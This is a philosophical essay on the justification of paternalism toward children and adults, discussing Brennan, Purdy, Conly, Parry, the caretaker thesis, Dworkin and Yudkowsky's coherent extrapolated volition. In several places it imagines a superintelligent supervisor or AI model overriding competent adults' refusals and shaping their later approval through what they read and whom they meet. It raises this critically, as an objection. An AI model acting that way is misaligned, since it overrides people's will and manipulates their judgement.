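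The choice between the will theory and the interest theory of rights matters little for paternalism. A will theorist can agree that parents must get medicine into a feverish toddler who spits it out, and an interest theorist can hold that adults have few interests more important than running their own lives. But the interest theory can give children full moral standing without giving them adults' freedoms, so people who defend paternalism towards children often favour it.

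### From guarding welfare to guarding choices

Harry Brighouse defended a position of this kind in 2002. He argued that children have welfare rights much like those of adults, such as a right to health care, but lack agency rights because they acquire the necessary capacities only gradually. In later work that Gheaus cites, Brighouse and Adam Swift explain agency rights as protecting a person's dignity as someone capable of judgement and choice, even when this "does not make her life go better". Brighouse was sceptical about giving children rights to religion and free expression. His doubt is easy to understand in the case of a six-year-old at a religious service, who is probably there because her parents brought her, so that her religious freedom would mostly be theirs.

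Brennan (2002), in *Children's Choices or Children's Interests*, describes a child's rights as changing gradually rather than falling into two separate lists. At first they protect her interests. As she becomes able to choose for herself, they come to protect her choices, including ones that do her no good. For example, when a girl with diabetes is four, her right to health care means that her parents must give her insulin even if she objects. At eleven she injects herself and decides when to do it, but her parents step in if she skips an injection. At eighteen she may refuse insulin, even though she will die without it.

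Gheaus suggests judging how far the change has gone by whether others can already hold children morally responsible for a choice. If they can, children should be free to make it. This is a useful check on parents, who cannot easily blame a fourteen-year-old for a decision while claiming she was unable to make it.

As the girl grows more competent, she will usually make better choices, so her parents will have fewer reasons to interfere. The hardest step, which Brennan's model leaves unexplained, is why they should stand back when she makes a terrible one. If her rights protect her interests when she is four, something other than her interest in staying alive must explain why they protect a refusal that will kill her at eighteen. Brennan's answer is that the girl has become autonomous, which brings back the problem of finding a standard of autonomy that most adults meet and most adolescents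 don't.

### Control as preparation

In *In Their Best Interest?* (1992), Laura Purdy argued against writers such as Howard Cohen who wanted equal rights for children. She thought that children need adult control to acquire self-control and other traits that a good adult life depends on. A boy who could leave school whenever he liked would have more freedom at twelve but might be less able to use his freedom at thirty. This explains why parents may overrule even a sensible choice. They may keep a twelve-year-old in school even if he is bored in class, makes good money selling trainers online, and is right that he would be happier working this year.

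This kind of preparation requires sacrifices from the child. Grill points out that a child has interests in a good life now and in a good life as an adult, and that these can conflict. Gheaus gives the example of a child who spends every waking hour practising music. The child may become a superb violinist and be grateful for it, yet have had no time for games or other play. Gheaus thinks children are entitled to unstructured time for its own sake. Someone who values childhood only as training would have to consider unstructured time wasted unless it taught the child something.

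The aim of preparing people for later life also gives no reason to stop paternalism at eighteen. Childhood is short compared with adult life, so people have longer to benefit from restrictions imposed then, as Grill observes. But this advantage declines slowly with age. Someone who lives to eighty has about seventy years to benefit from a compulsory year of education at ten, and about fifty-five to benefit from one at twenty-five. Many twenty-five-year-olds would probably gain from a compulsory year of learning to budget and cook. Grill suspects that people reach their greatest autonomy at around thirty, if they ever reach a single peak. He adds that forcing someone to protect her future autonomy may impose a ranking of values on her, since she may care more about something else.

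### What "best interests" leaves open

Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration", as an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes. The word "a" allows for other considerations, as any workable version of the principle must. Parents who always had to do what was best for their daughter could hardly have a second child, or move to a town with less for her to do in order to look after a grandmother. Most people expect parents to look after a child well and to avoid serious harm, which is a lower standard than doing what is best.

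People also disagree about what a child's interests are. In Re E, the doctors wanted the boy to live, while his parents believed that accepting a blood transfusion would be a grave wrong against God. More medical evidence could not have resolved that dispute. Parents and doctors can both be wrong about such a question, so both should have to give reasons that others can examine.

The child's own opinion raises a further difficulty. The Convention requires adults to give it due weight, and Gheaus remarks that it is unclear how this fits with their right to override it. Adults could treat her opinion as evidence about her interests, since she may know better than they do whether she is being bullied. But then it would have no weight once they learned the facts another way. If it still has weight, as most people would think, then adults owe her something besides promoting her interests.

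English law also requires doctors and relatives to act in the best interests of adults who lack the mental capacity to decide for themselves. The principle therefore guides people who already have authority over someone, but it doesn't explain why anyone has authority over a competent child and not over a competent adult.

### An uncle with toothache

A ten-year-old girl and her forty-year-old uncle each have a tooth abscess, and the infection may spread. Both refuse to see a dentist because they are frightened. Most people would say that the girl's parents must take her anyway, but that nobody may force her uncle to go. Yet his interest in avoiding a dangerous infection is as strong as hers. If her interest is enough to give others a duty to get her treated, a defender of the argument from protecting interests has to identify something else about the uncle's case that prevents his interest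 from creating the same duty.

There are two main reasons why it might be wrong to overrule the adult but not the child. Being overruled might harm the adult more than the child, so that his interests on balance favour leaving him alone. Or he might have a right to refuse help even when accepting it would serve his interests best.

Grill gives several reasons why interference may harm children less than adults. Children who don't yet make systematic plans have none for other people to upset. Children are also used to adults controlling them, and suffer less stigma from it. Grill adds that many children are nevertheless oppressed, and that people help to perpetuate this by describing them as having no proper will of their own. The point about habit is especially suspect, because a husband who had always ordered his wife about could also say that she was used to it.

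Terlazzo develops a better version of the argument in *Autonomy and Settling* (2015). She thinks appeals to autonomy fail to explain why adults but not children should be exempt from paternalism, and she appeals to wellbeing instead. Adults settle on a religion, a partner or a line of work, and much of their wellbeing comes to depend on these commitments. Even the commitments they later give up remain part of who they are. Terlazzo says it matters far more to her that she used to be, for example, a Catholic than that she used to eat kale occasionally. Overriding an adult's commitments can therefore do serious damage. Most children have not yet settled on much, so they lose less when someone overrides their choices.

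This argument doesn't require adults to be especially rational. A man may have drifted into farming without much thought and still be miserable if somebody makes him stop. Terlazzo says her justification would still hold even if people turned out to have much less capacity for autonomy than philosophers suppose, so it could be compatible with most of the research on how badly adults reason.

It protects some choices much better than others, though. Few people are committed to going without a seat belt, and Terlazzo accepts that such a preference is less likely than a religion to count as a commitment. She still thinks her argument gives some reason against even trivial paternalism. Commitments also don't begin at eighteen. The boy in Re E had one at fifteen, and some people still have none at forty.

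More importantly, the harm of overruling an adult rules out interference only if it is greater than the benefit. Suppose that overruling a person takes 2 units of wellbeing from a child and 8 from an adult, and that steering either away from a mistake is worth 10. An ordinary person who interferes is right half the time and otherwise makes no difference, so the expected benefit is 5, which is more than the child loses but less than the adult loses. The superintelligent supervisor is always right, so the benefit is 10, which is more than either loses.

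| Who interferes | Expected gain | Net effect on a child | Net effect on an adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person | 5 | +3 | −3 |
| Supervisor | 10 | +8 | +2 |

The figures are invented, but any fixed loss below 10 would eventually lead to the same result. The supervisor should then overrule an adult whom nobody should overrule when humans do the judging, although nothing about the adult has changed.

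Even a child should not have to accept every small improvement to her life. A distinction dating from 2017 separates compensatory from non-compensatory paternalism. Compensatory paternalism makes up for an ability that a person lacks, as when a father holds his four-year-old's hand beside a busy road. It is usually permissible towards children. Non-compensatory paternalism benefits someone in other ways, and is much harder to justify. Suppose a twelve-year-old girl is able to choose a hobby for herself, and her parents make her give up chess for tennis because tennis would make her slightly happier. Her interests alone might favour tennis, but her parents do not seem entitled to make that choice for her.

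Whether the distinction protects adults depends on what counts as lacking an ability. The girl has all the ability an ordinary adult would need to choose between chess and tennis. But everyone lacks abilities compared with the supervisor, so a supervisor that used itself as the standard could describe all its interference as compensatory.

### Conly's case for overruling adults

In *Against Autonomy*, Conly (2013) accepts that costs and benefits should decide when paternalism is permissible, and concludes that governments should use it on adults more often. She would ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, increase compulsory saving and limit how much people may borrow. She gives the example of a man about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. If he would not listen, she would pull his arm away from his mouth. She thinks many everyday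 choices are essentially like his. Smokers have heard about cancer, for instance, but most do not grasp the danger vividly and later wish they had never started.

The antifreeze case is too easy to support so broad a conclusion. The man doesn't want to drink poison, so stopping him is soft paternalism, like holding someone back from Mill's unsafe bridge. A smoker who has watched his father die of lung cancer and still enjoys a cigarette after dinner is not mistaken in that way. Conly replies that there is no clear point at which a person counts as properly informed. She is right, but the difference between being informed and uninformed can be real without a sharp boundary, as Schrag's comparison with dawn suggests.

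She is also less interventionist than her title suggests. She would not arrange people's marriages, although by her account half of marriages end in divorce, because outsiders cannot predict which couples will be happy and because people value falling in love and finding a partner for themselves, even when it ends badly. She takes a similar view of careers, where experts make big mistakes, such as when twelve publishers turned down the first Harry Potter book.

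The first of these reasons would not apply to a supervisor that could predict which marriages would last. The second still might, because even a perfect matchmaker would deprive people of the search, and Conly thinks a good paternalist respects people's ends and corrects only how they pursue them. But this protects only activities that people value for their own sake, and hardly anyone values choosing a pension that way.

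Conly's main safeguard against tyranny would disappear. She argues that everyone shares the same weaknesses in reasoning, so these give no group a claim to rule the others. She thinks citizens should restrain themselves through a democratically elected government, whose lawmakers should remember that they make mistakes too. The supervisor doesn't share those weaknesses, so an argument that supports democracy among equally fallible people would seem to favour giving power to something far less fallible.

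Conly hopes that recognising human frailty would make people kinder, so that they might stop telling someone who is sick or bankrupt that he deserves it. Such kindness would be welcome, but it doesn't require coercion, because people can help a man with his debts without having had the power to stop him from borrowing.

Grill draws a different lesson from the same research. If adults deserve respect for their choices even though they often reason badly, good reasoning cannot be the whole basis of that respect. This makes it harder to deny children similar respect. Conly would narrow the difference between children and adults by giving adults' choices less protection, and Grill by giving children's choices more.

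### A right to control one's own good

The other way to explain the uncle's case is to say that he has a right that no benefit, however large, can outweigh. Parry (2024), in *Why Paternalism is Wrong (When it is Wrong)*, compares a person's good with her body and her property. If a neighbour borrows a woman's car without asking and brings it back clean with a full tank, he has still wronged her, because the car was hers to lend. Parry argues that competent people have similar control over whether others may use their good. Once someone refuses a benefit, others may no longer use it to justify what they do to her.

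The forty-two-year-old patient would rather risk death from an infected foot than have it amputated. If her surgeon merely gave great weight to her autonomy, a large enough benefit to her from operating would outweigh it. On Parry's account, her refusal removes that benefit from consideration, whatever its size. It doesn't remove reasons concerning other people, so doctors could still isolate her if she had a dangerous infection that could spread through the ward.

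Van Oosterum contrasts Parry's account, on which a refusal excludes certain justifications, with those of David Enoch and Daniel Groll, on which it excludes certain motives. The accounts differ when reasons are mixed. Suppose a hotel owner bans smoking in the bedrooms because he worries about his guests' lungs, although the risk of fire would be reason enough. He has acted wrongly if his motive is what matters, but not if it is enough that the ban can be justified without appealing to the smokers' own good.

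Groll holds that a competent adult has a right to be the only person who acts solely, or overridingly, for his own good. Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights*, replies that competent adults have no such right and that Groll has misidentified the right they do have. Groll's right looks too broad if taken literally. A friend who brings soup to a man with flu may be acting purely for his good, and she wrongs nobody. Parry's version fits this case better, because it implies that the friend acts wrongly only if the man refuses the soup and she insists.

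Parry has since described the wrong more broadly. In the 2024 talk, it was trying to benefit someone against her will. LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026), which summarises the published paper, describes it as trying to benefit us "without adequately consulting our will". The broader version would apply to a supervisor that arranged everyone's life so smoothly that nobody noticed anything to refuse.

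Parry gives this right only to competent people. The comparison with property suggests that a child's good could still belong to her while her parents manage it. If an eight-year-old girl inherits her grandmother's savings, she owns the money, but trustees manage it until she is older and must use it for her benefit. An adult owner keeps control even if someone else would manage her property better, which gives a convincing reason for the threshold standard that the argument from incompetence had trouble defending. But it doesn't show where the threshold lies, so the difficulty about fifteen-year-olds remains.

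Accepting the right also means sometimes letting a competent adult die of an illness that a ten-minute treatment would cure, if he has understood the facts and still says no. Conly would call that cruelty. Friends may go on arguing with him, and doctors may check that he isn't confused or under pressure, but these efforts will occasionally fail.

### Asking for help and getting it anyway

The supervisor knows what is good for people better than they do, so if interests are all that matter, it is justified in making the uncle go to the dentist.

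If choosing counts as one interest among others, the supervisor would leave people alone much of the time. It would let a man who loves cooking keep making mediocre dinners, and let people keep choosing unsuitable partners. It would step in when the stakes were high and the person cared little about making the choice herself. Many people might like such a life. But each of their freedoms would last only while the supervisor's calculations favoured it, and they would have no grounds for complaint if those calculations changed. Gheaus says that competent adults presumably have a right *not* to have a custodian, and only a right of that sort would rule the supervisor out.

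AI researchers now face a version of this problem when designing systems. *Positive Alignment*, by researchers at several universities and at companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes that AI systems should actively help people to flourish as well as avoid harming them. The researchers warn that such help could become paternalistic if a system had hidden values, steered users towards a narrow set of goals and justified the steering as benevolent. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them act on their own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which others define or enforce those goals for them. People who want a system that only follows instructions should be able to choose one.

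This is close to what Parry's right would require, since users decide how the system may serve their good. The difficult cases arise when someone changes her mind. Suppose a woman tells her AI assistant in January to keep her off gambling websites, and in March tells it to let her back on. If it refuses, it can cite her earlier consent, but it is also acting against her present will. A delay of a day or two, which she accepted when she set the limit, seems as reasonable as Dworkin's waiting period. If the assistant never released her, one decision in January would bind her for life, and it would be hard to call that guidance she had consented to.

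Parents don't need a child's authorisation to block a gambling website. On the interest view, her interest in not losing her savings is enough to justify the block, although her parents should explain it and relax the limits as she grows up. A supervisor that treated adults this way would be doing what the researchers warn against, even if it had correctly identified each adult's higher-order goals.

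### Interests that do not wait for adulthood

Purdy's argument depends on the child growing up. Preparation for adult life cannot justify making a dying nine-year-old study fractions. The general argument from protecting interests still applies to her, because she has interests in pain relief, company and play. Adults may overrule her to protect these interests, for example by giving her an injection she dislikes so that she can sleep. Gheaus argues that rights to the distinctive goods of childhood do not depend on how likely a child is to grow up. She adds that only children's rights are universal among human beings, because some people die before adulthood.

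On Brennan's view, control should end when a person becomes able to choose for herself, at whatever age that happens. Someone who never becomes able to do so remains under protection for life. Gheaus adds that people with the potential for autonomy have a right to be helped to develop it, at least where the burden of helping is not excessive. A supervisor that kept them dependent would therefore wrong them on this view too.

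She also imagines people who come into existence with adult bodies and fully developed reasoning. She thinks they would still be entitled to protection from their own misinformed decisions, because they would lack experience, which takes time to acquire. The same reasoning could apply to ordinary adults. If a supervisor transformed medicine, money and work every few years, a woman of fifty might repeatedly be almost as inexperienced as these imagined people.

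But Gheaus says that others would owe such newcomers information, and chances to practise making decisions where mistakes would do little harm. Some protection while they adjust might then be reasonable, as it is for someone learning to drive on the other side of the road. However, if the supervisor kept changing the world faster than people could learn about it, the supervisor would be prolonging the inexperience that its authority was based on.

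## Testing the caretaker thesis

Defenders of interest protection found it hard to explain why a girl whose parents must give her insulin at four may refuse it at eighteen. The caretaker thesis is an attempt to base both rules on the value of choice. David Archard's *Children: Rights and Childhood* (2015, first published in 1993) contrasts it with the views of child liberationists such as Howard Cohen. Both sides think that running one's own life matters enormously. Liberationists conclude that children should start now, whereas defenders of the caretaker thesis think it matters too much to leave to someone who can't yet do it. On their view, an adult should make the child's choices for her until she is able to make them herself.

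### What a caretaker has to work out

The caretaker should choose as the child would if she were competent, and should consider the interests of the adult she will become, which is different from doing what is best for her. Suppose a six-year-old girl could donate bone marrow to her brother, who has leukaemia. The procedure would hurt, carry a small risk and do nothing for her own health. Someone who considered only her interests would have to find some benefit to her, perhaps that she would keep her brother. A caretaker could say that the girl would want to help him if she understood. Taking the marrow would not be paternalism, because it would be done for the brother's good, but the case shows how the two standards differ. Competent people sometimes choose what is worse for them because they care about something else, so a caretaker has to be ready to choose what is worse for the child.

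By contrast, regard for the future adult makes interests relevant again. If the brother needed a kidney, the caretaker would have to consider how living with only one would affect the girl at forty.

Archard describes the thesis without fully accepting it. Lugtig (1996) reports in *A Review of David Archard's Children* that Archard objects to it because it takes self-determination away from children as a group without assessing anyone's competence. He thinks that adolescents should be capable of voting, and Grill mentions evidence Archard cites that eleven-year-olds typically have as good a political vocabulary as many adults. A defender can meet this objection by saying that parents should hand over control sooner. Lugtig's review also raises a more serious doubt about whether parents have any free self-determination left to hand over, since by the time the child grows up they will have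 shaped her to fit their own ideal of who she should be.

### Hart, Rawls, Dworkin and Feinberg

Several philosophers have proposed rules of this kind. H. L. A. Hart needed one to fit small children into the will theory of rights. Under his rule, a proxy chooses for the child only while she is unable to, and in recognition that she will one day choose for herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on children's rights points out that it is unclear whether the proxy should be the person most likely to guess the child's choices or simply her parent. It adds that someone other than the proxy and the child, probably the state, must be able to enforce the proxy's duty.

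In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls says guardians should choose as they have reason to believe others would choose "if they were at the age of reason and deciding rationally". A guardian should follow the person's own settled aims as far as these are known and not irrational. If they are unknown, the guardian should secure what Rawls calls primary goods, such as liberty, opportunity and income, which are useful to people whatever else they want.

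Dworkin appeals to the child's actual future opinion. He calls parental paternalism "a wager by the parent" that the child, even if she protests now, will later recognise the wisdom of the restrictions.

Joel Feinberg described "rights-in-trust", which adults hold for a child until she can exercise them but could violate before then. A surgeon who sterilised a healthy toddler would violate her right to decide whether to have children, some twenty years before she could exercise it. Feinberg grouped these rights under a "right to an open future". He was responding to *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, a 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school earlier than the law normally allowed.

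These rules differ in what counts as a mistake. Hart's proxy and Rawls's guardian answer a hypothetical question, so no later event can prove them wrong. Dworkin's parent makes a prediction that the child can refute once grown. Feinberg's trustee fails by closing off an important option, even if the child never wants it.

### The violinist and the marine biologist

"As the child would choose if she were competent" can mean two things. The first is that the caretaker should make the choice that the child, once grown up, would want made. Suppose a seven-year-old girl begs to give up the violin, and her parents make her practise for three hours every day. At thirty she plays in an orchestra and is grateful to them. If they had let her stop, she would have spent the time looking into rock pools, become a marine biologist and been grateful to them for letting her stop.

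| Adult at thirty | Her view of being made to practise | Her view of being allowed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Violinist | Grateful | Glad it never happened |
| Marine biologist | Glad it never happened | Grateful |

The caretaker is looking for an upbringing that the resulting adult would approve of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes the general objection that the adult's nature depends on the choices others make for the child, so different adults could each approve of the upbringing that produced them. Both of the girl's possible upbringings pass this test, so her parents cannot use it to choose between them. A solicitor acting for a client abroad can be right or wrong about the client's wishes because the client already has them, whereas the girl's parents help to cause the wishes they are trying to consult.

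They could break the tie by asking which adult would be more grateful, but this would favour parents who raise fanatics. They could sensibly ask instead which adult would have the better life, but that question is about the child's interests, and anyone who settles the matter that way is no longer using the caretaker thesis.

The parents also cannot avoid the problem by leaving the girl unshaped, because letting her stop would shape her too, as would living near a beach. Camporesi (2013), in *Bend it like Beckham!*, a paper about genetic tests for children's athletic potential, reports Archard's view that parents cannot avoid forming their children's characters and should not want to. Archard also thinks that a good upbringing develops a child's talents, even though this sometimes limits her self-determination.

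### Subtracting the childishness

On the second reading, the caretaker imagines an adult version of the child as she is today. He mentally removes her childish beliefs and desires, adds adult ones where needed, and asks what this person would choose. It would no longer matter that different upbringings produce different adults.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry questions whether enough of the child would remain once her childish desires were removed. The girl hates practising the violin because her fingers hurt and her friends are outside. If those reasons are childish, her parents have to remove them, and they are left with a person who hums to herself, is slow to give up and likes animals. Those traits don't settle whether she should choose the violin or the beach, so the answer comes mostly from what her parents put in place of the childish desires. She will probably keep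 practising if they add an adult's patience, but will probably stop if they add an adult's knowledge of how few violinists make a living.

An older child keeps more of his own character when we imagine him with an adult's powers of reasoning. The boy in Re E was fifteen, had a religion and had thought about his illness, so anyone who knew him could have said what he would choose with those powers. But a child with this much character is also close to being able to answer for himself, so the second reading works best for the children who least need a caretaker.

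Some parents try to predict from their child's genes what the child will be like as an adult. Camporesi counted at least seven American companies selling genetic tests for sporting ability directly to the public. One father wrote in a testimonial that his nine-year-old daughter now knew she had an advantage in sprinting and strength. The family could use this to market her athletic career and, he hoped, win her a scholarship. The best-supported gene in these tests accounts for only about 2% of the variation in muscle performance. Even a perfect test would only show what she could become good at, and she might prefer chess even if she had a talent for sprinting.

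### Gratitude that the training produced

Dworkin's version seems to do better, because the parents can wait and find out. Carter's *Justifying Paternalism* (1976) developed a full theory from this kind of consent. On her account, an interference can be justified if the person consents to it beforehand or afterwards, or is disposed to consent if asked or given relevant information. Critics attacked the theory at length, and Eric Chwang, who defends the idea of later consent, acknowledges that it is now widely considered dead.

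The violinist's case shows one reason. Practising three hours a day for ten years gave her a trained ear, friends who are musicians and a conviction that a life without music would hardly be worth living. When she approves of the training now, she is judging it by standards that it gave her. Her gratitude is sincere, and she may well be right, but her parents cannot offer it as independent support for their decision.

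In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argues that a person's later acceptance is not enough to justify paternalism. He imagines two people in full possession of their reason who hold different religious or philosophical beliefs, and a psychological process that could convert each to the other's view. Both would come to accept their new beliefs conscientiously, but he says that nobody may put them through it against their wishes. He also requires that the person's reason be evidently failing or absent at the time, and that the intervention be guided by what the person is known to care about. The second requirement protects a committed adult, but it does less for a seven-year-old, who has few lasting aims.

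Children do not always come to approve, however. Camporesi discusses the tennis player Andre Agassi, whose father allegedly tied a racket to his hand when he was three and made him return balls from a machine built for the purpose. Agassi became one of the best players in the world and wrote an autobiography full of resentment at how his father had raised him. His complaint deserves more weight than the violinist's gratitude, because success and a lifetime in tennis should both have inclined him to approve. Parents also hear more from the successes, because nobody interviews the many more children who practised for years and did not end up in an orchestra.

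Being glad that something happened is also different from agreeing that others were entitled to do it. A journalist whose brother hides her passport may miss a flight to a war zone and later learn that a shell hit her hotel. She can be thankful to be alive and still tell him never to do it again. Carter's kind of theory requires her to accept her brother's right to interfere. But most grown-up children who say "I'm glad you made me" are probably talking about the result.

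Re E is a rare case in which the later self gave something like a verdict, since the boy refused transfusions as soon as he was old enough. If his doctors were counting on his later agreement, they seem to have been wrong. A defender of the caretaker thesis could still say they were right to treat him, because without the transfusions he might never have lived to make an adult's choice. Preserving a child's power to choose is therefore different from choosing as the child would, although the thesis combines them. His refusal at eighteen also followed an upbringing as a Jehovah's Witness. If upbringing makes the violinist's approval suspect, it must make the boy's disapproval suspect too, and nobody could consult a version of him unaffected by any upbringing.

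### A narrower job for the caretaker

The best repair is to look for things that almost any adult the child might become would want. Husak opens *Paternalism and Consent* with a suitable case. Four-year-old Billy skips his vegetables and eats only his ice cream, even after his father explains the reasons for a balanced diet. Billy will need a body that works whether he becomes a violinist, a farmer or a monk, so his father can predict adult Billy's approval without first deciding who adult Billy should be.

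Dworkin describes health in much this way, as something a person would want in order to pursue his own good, however he conceives it. Being able to read, reason and live with other people would also qualify, as would a reasonable range of options. Feinberg sometimes wrote as if education should leave a child as many opportunities as possible, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes good objections to that. Nobody knows how to count opportunities, and serious training in anything closes some of them. A child is hardly wronged if she doesn't learn every instrument in the orchestra. Claudia Mills, whose criticism Camporesi discusses, thinks that parents who try to keep every option open leave their children frantically sampling activities, with no time to be idle. A child needs only to be able to think for herself when she grows up and to have several good lives to choose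 from.

Approval can then have a modest role as a check. It should count only if the person would still approve after learning how she came to do so, and if her upbringing left her able to disapprove. The violinist's gratitude would count for something if she had met other kinds of people, read what former child musicians say about their training, and been free to leave at sixteen, but for very little if her parents had taught her that people who give up music are failures.

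What remains should increasingly be up to the child. Feinberg thought that a child can contribute more and more to making her own self and circumstances, so that the adult she becomes is partly her own work. Lugtig, who had been a social worker with street youth in Canada, shows why this should not wait until the child is fully competent. The young people Lugtig worked with wanted both guidance and independence, but the state offered them either a place with their families or substitute carers, or nothing until they were old enough to live alone. A caretaker who keeps control until the child is competent and then gives it up separates care from freedom in the same way.

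Under the repaired thesis, the parents may make their daughter try the violin for long enough to find out what playing is like, but they may not make her practise three hours a day against her will. The thesis also does not justify many things ordinary parents do, such as taking their children to church or choosing one school over another. Parents may be entitled to do these things, but they need another justification, perhaps from their role as parents.

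The repair has a drawback, because a list of things that almost anyone would want includes little that is specific to this particular child. In most everyday cases, the repaired thesis will support the same decisions as the view that adults should protect her interests. It still differs somewhat, because it treats her future power to choose as something adults hold for her and may not trade away to make her slightly happier.

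The caretaker thesis depends more than interest protection does on the child growing up. A dying nine-year-old will never take control of her own life, and no future adult can approve of her parents' decisions, so they would have to fall back on her present interests. If they tried to imagine what she would want as an adult, they would have to imagine an adult who also had a few months to live, and who might well choose something she could enjoy now, such as a trip to the sea.

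### An adult can answer now

A caretaker holds a child's authority in trust because the child cannot yet use it herself. A competent adult already uses her own, so there is none for anyone else to hold. A superintelligent supervisor does not need to work out what a forty-year-old woman would choose if she were competent, because it can ask her. In this form, the thesis does not extend to competent adults.

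The supervisor might appeal to the woman's future, as her parents once did, and say that at seventy she will regret having spent her savings on a boat. But when she was a child, her future adult self had a special claim because that self would be the first able to take charge of her life. The woman at seventy has no such claim over the woman at forty. She may be wiser, but both are competent, and the forty-year-old has to live through the thirty years in between.

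The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the same asymmetry. An adult may take up a sport that could disable her and might leave her less free later, but a child may not bind her adult self in that way. One reason is that adults have a general minimal ability to choose. Another is that childhood shapes the rest of life in ways that are hard to undo. The second reason would also apply to some adult decisions, such as taking an addictive drug or having a child, so the case against paternalism over adults has to rest mainly on the first.

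Adults also have more than one possible future. The woman who buys the boat may become a sailor who thinks it was the best money she ever spent. If she saves instead, she may become someone who cannot imagine being so reckless. Luck also affects how people later judge their choices. Dworkin says that a driver who finds seat belts too inconvenient would, after a serious injury, look back and admit that the inconvenience was not so bad. No doubt he would, but most people who leave their belts off will not have that accident, and a driver who reaches seventy unhurt may be satisfied with his choice.

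The thesis becomes far more dangerous if the caretaker chooses as people would "if they were fully rational", and not merely "if they were competent", because everyone would then need a caretaker. Dworkin attributes a similar argument to idealist philosophers, who held that adults share children's deficiencies to some extent, so a government that overrules adults only does what they would do if they were fully rational and does not really oppose their will. Dworkin saw no advantage in concealing an interference with liberty like this. He refers readers to Isaiah Berlin, who called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if he were something he is not with what he actually chooses. Unlike an infant, an adult has already made a choice, which the hypothetical one would replace.

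The woman of forty-two refuses to have her infected foot amputated, and the supervisor predicts that she would agree if she knew what life with a prosthesis was like. It can tell her, show her films and introduce her to people who have had the operation. If she still refuses, either the prediction was wrong or the supervisor was imagining a woman who had changed in some way besides learning more, perhaps by caring less about keeping her body whole. In the second case, it would be acting on somebody else's wishes.

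Dworkin's example of Odysseus is a better model for paternalism over adults. Odysseus knew what the Sirens' song would do to him, so he ordered his men to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he later begged for release. They were following an actual instruction that he gave while thinking clearly. Dworkin hoped to extend this model to whole societies through his social insurance policies. He admitted that citizens would be signing something close to a blank cheque, and that an argument about what rational people would accept can be a disguised argument about values. A supervisor with a reputation for perfect rationality could win every such argument, so its powers should depend on what people have actually agreed to.

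### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something like a caretaker for all of humanity. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he suggested that a superintelligent AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. "Coherent" meant that the AI should not act on these improved wishes where they conflicted, and Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier for disagreement to prevent an action than for agreement to cause one.

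He illustrated the idea with a man who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. The man asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Anyone who wants to give him what he wants should hand him box B. The case is like Mill's bridge, since a simple mistake of fact keeps the man from his goal and one sentence would correct it.

The phrase about growing up further together is much more ambitious, and it raises the violinist's problem again on a larger scale. What people would become after centuries of further growth depends on what they learned first, whom they met and which arguments they heard while still undecided. Different routes could lead to different people, each glad of the route they took. Yudkowsky's restriction to wishes that cohere would help, but somebody would still have to decide which routes count.

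His proposal is gentler than it may sound. He aimed, among other things, to keep humanity in charge of its own destiny, and it is quite possible that people's wiser selves would want the AI to let individuals make their own mistakes. Many adults are glad that their parents let them fall off a bicycle. But the woman with the infected foot could not rely on being left alone, because the AI would do so only if its model of improved human beings favoured it. Her refusal would be just one more piece of evidence for the model. Under the caretaker thesis as it applies to children, by contrast, a competent person's refusal is final.

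Yudkowsky soon considered the paper out of date. On the website Arbital, he later wrote that coherent extrapolated volition should not be the goal of the first advanced AI that anyone tried to build, though it might suit a second one. He favoured giving the first system limited tasks and making sure that its operators could correct it. He changed his view mainly for engineering reasons, because he thought the original goal too complicated to get right at the first attempt. Adults could not use this reason to object to the supervisor imagined here, which by stipulation makes no such errors. They would need to reject the idea that their improved selves may overrule them.

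### When the supervisor can shape the verdict

Suppose the supervisor ignores all this, overrules a thousand adults, and finds that nearly all of them are grateful ten years later. With human parents, gratitude on that scale would be some evidence that they had done well. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely people are to approve of good treatment than of bad.

The figures below are invented and assume even odds that an interference was good for the person. Ordinary parents have some influence over what their children come to think, so the children approve of even bad treatment 40% of the time. The supervisor has far more influence, so nearly everybody approves of whatever it does.

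| Who interfered | Chance of approval if it was good for her | Chance of approval if it was bad for her | Chance it was good, once she approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary parents | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Supervisor | 99% | 98% | Just over 50% |

Approval of the parents moves the odds from even to two to one. Approval of the supervisor hardly moves them at all.

The supervisor could get this result without brainwashing anyone, by influencing which books people read and whom they met, or by asking for their opinion on a good day. It could even leave their minds alone and choose only interferences it predicted they would come to approve of. Their gratitude would look the same whether an interference was good for them or merely easy to get used to.

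A defender can object that the odds should not start even, because this supervisor is benevolent and nearly always right. That is true in the imaginary case, but then people's confidence comes from what they already know about the supervisor, and their later approval adds almost nothing. The difficulty is worse if approval is instead what makes the interference legitimate, as it is for Carter, because a supervisor that could produce approval at will could make nearly anything legitimate.

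Parents have less power to do this, partly because other people also influence their children. Their daughter has grandparents, teachers and a best friend whose family does everything differently, and at fifteen she may reject most of what her parents taught her. If she accepts some of it at thirty, she has seen alternatives. A supervisor in charge of everybody would leave people no alternatives to compare. It could preserve some by keeping out of large parts of people's lives and letting them hear from its critics. It could also ask for consent first, which is usually better than predicting gratitude. But if it had spent years teaching people to distrust their own judgement, their consent would be no more independent than their later gratitude.

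## Testing the arguments from stage of life and parenthood

Every justification so far is hard to apply to adolescents, because most of them already have the abilities adults need to run their own lives. Franklin-Hall and Schroeder try to avoid this problem by basing their justifications on something other than the adolescent's mental abilities. Franklin-Hall appeals to her stage of life, and Schroeder to who is overruling her.

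### Low standards for freedom, high hopes for education

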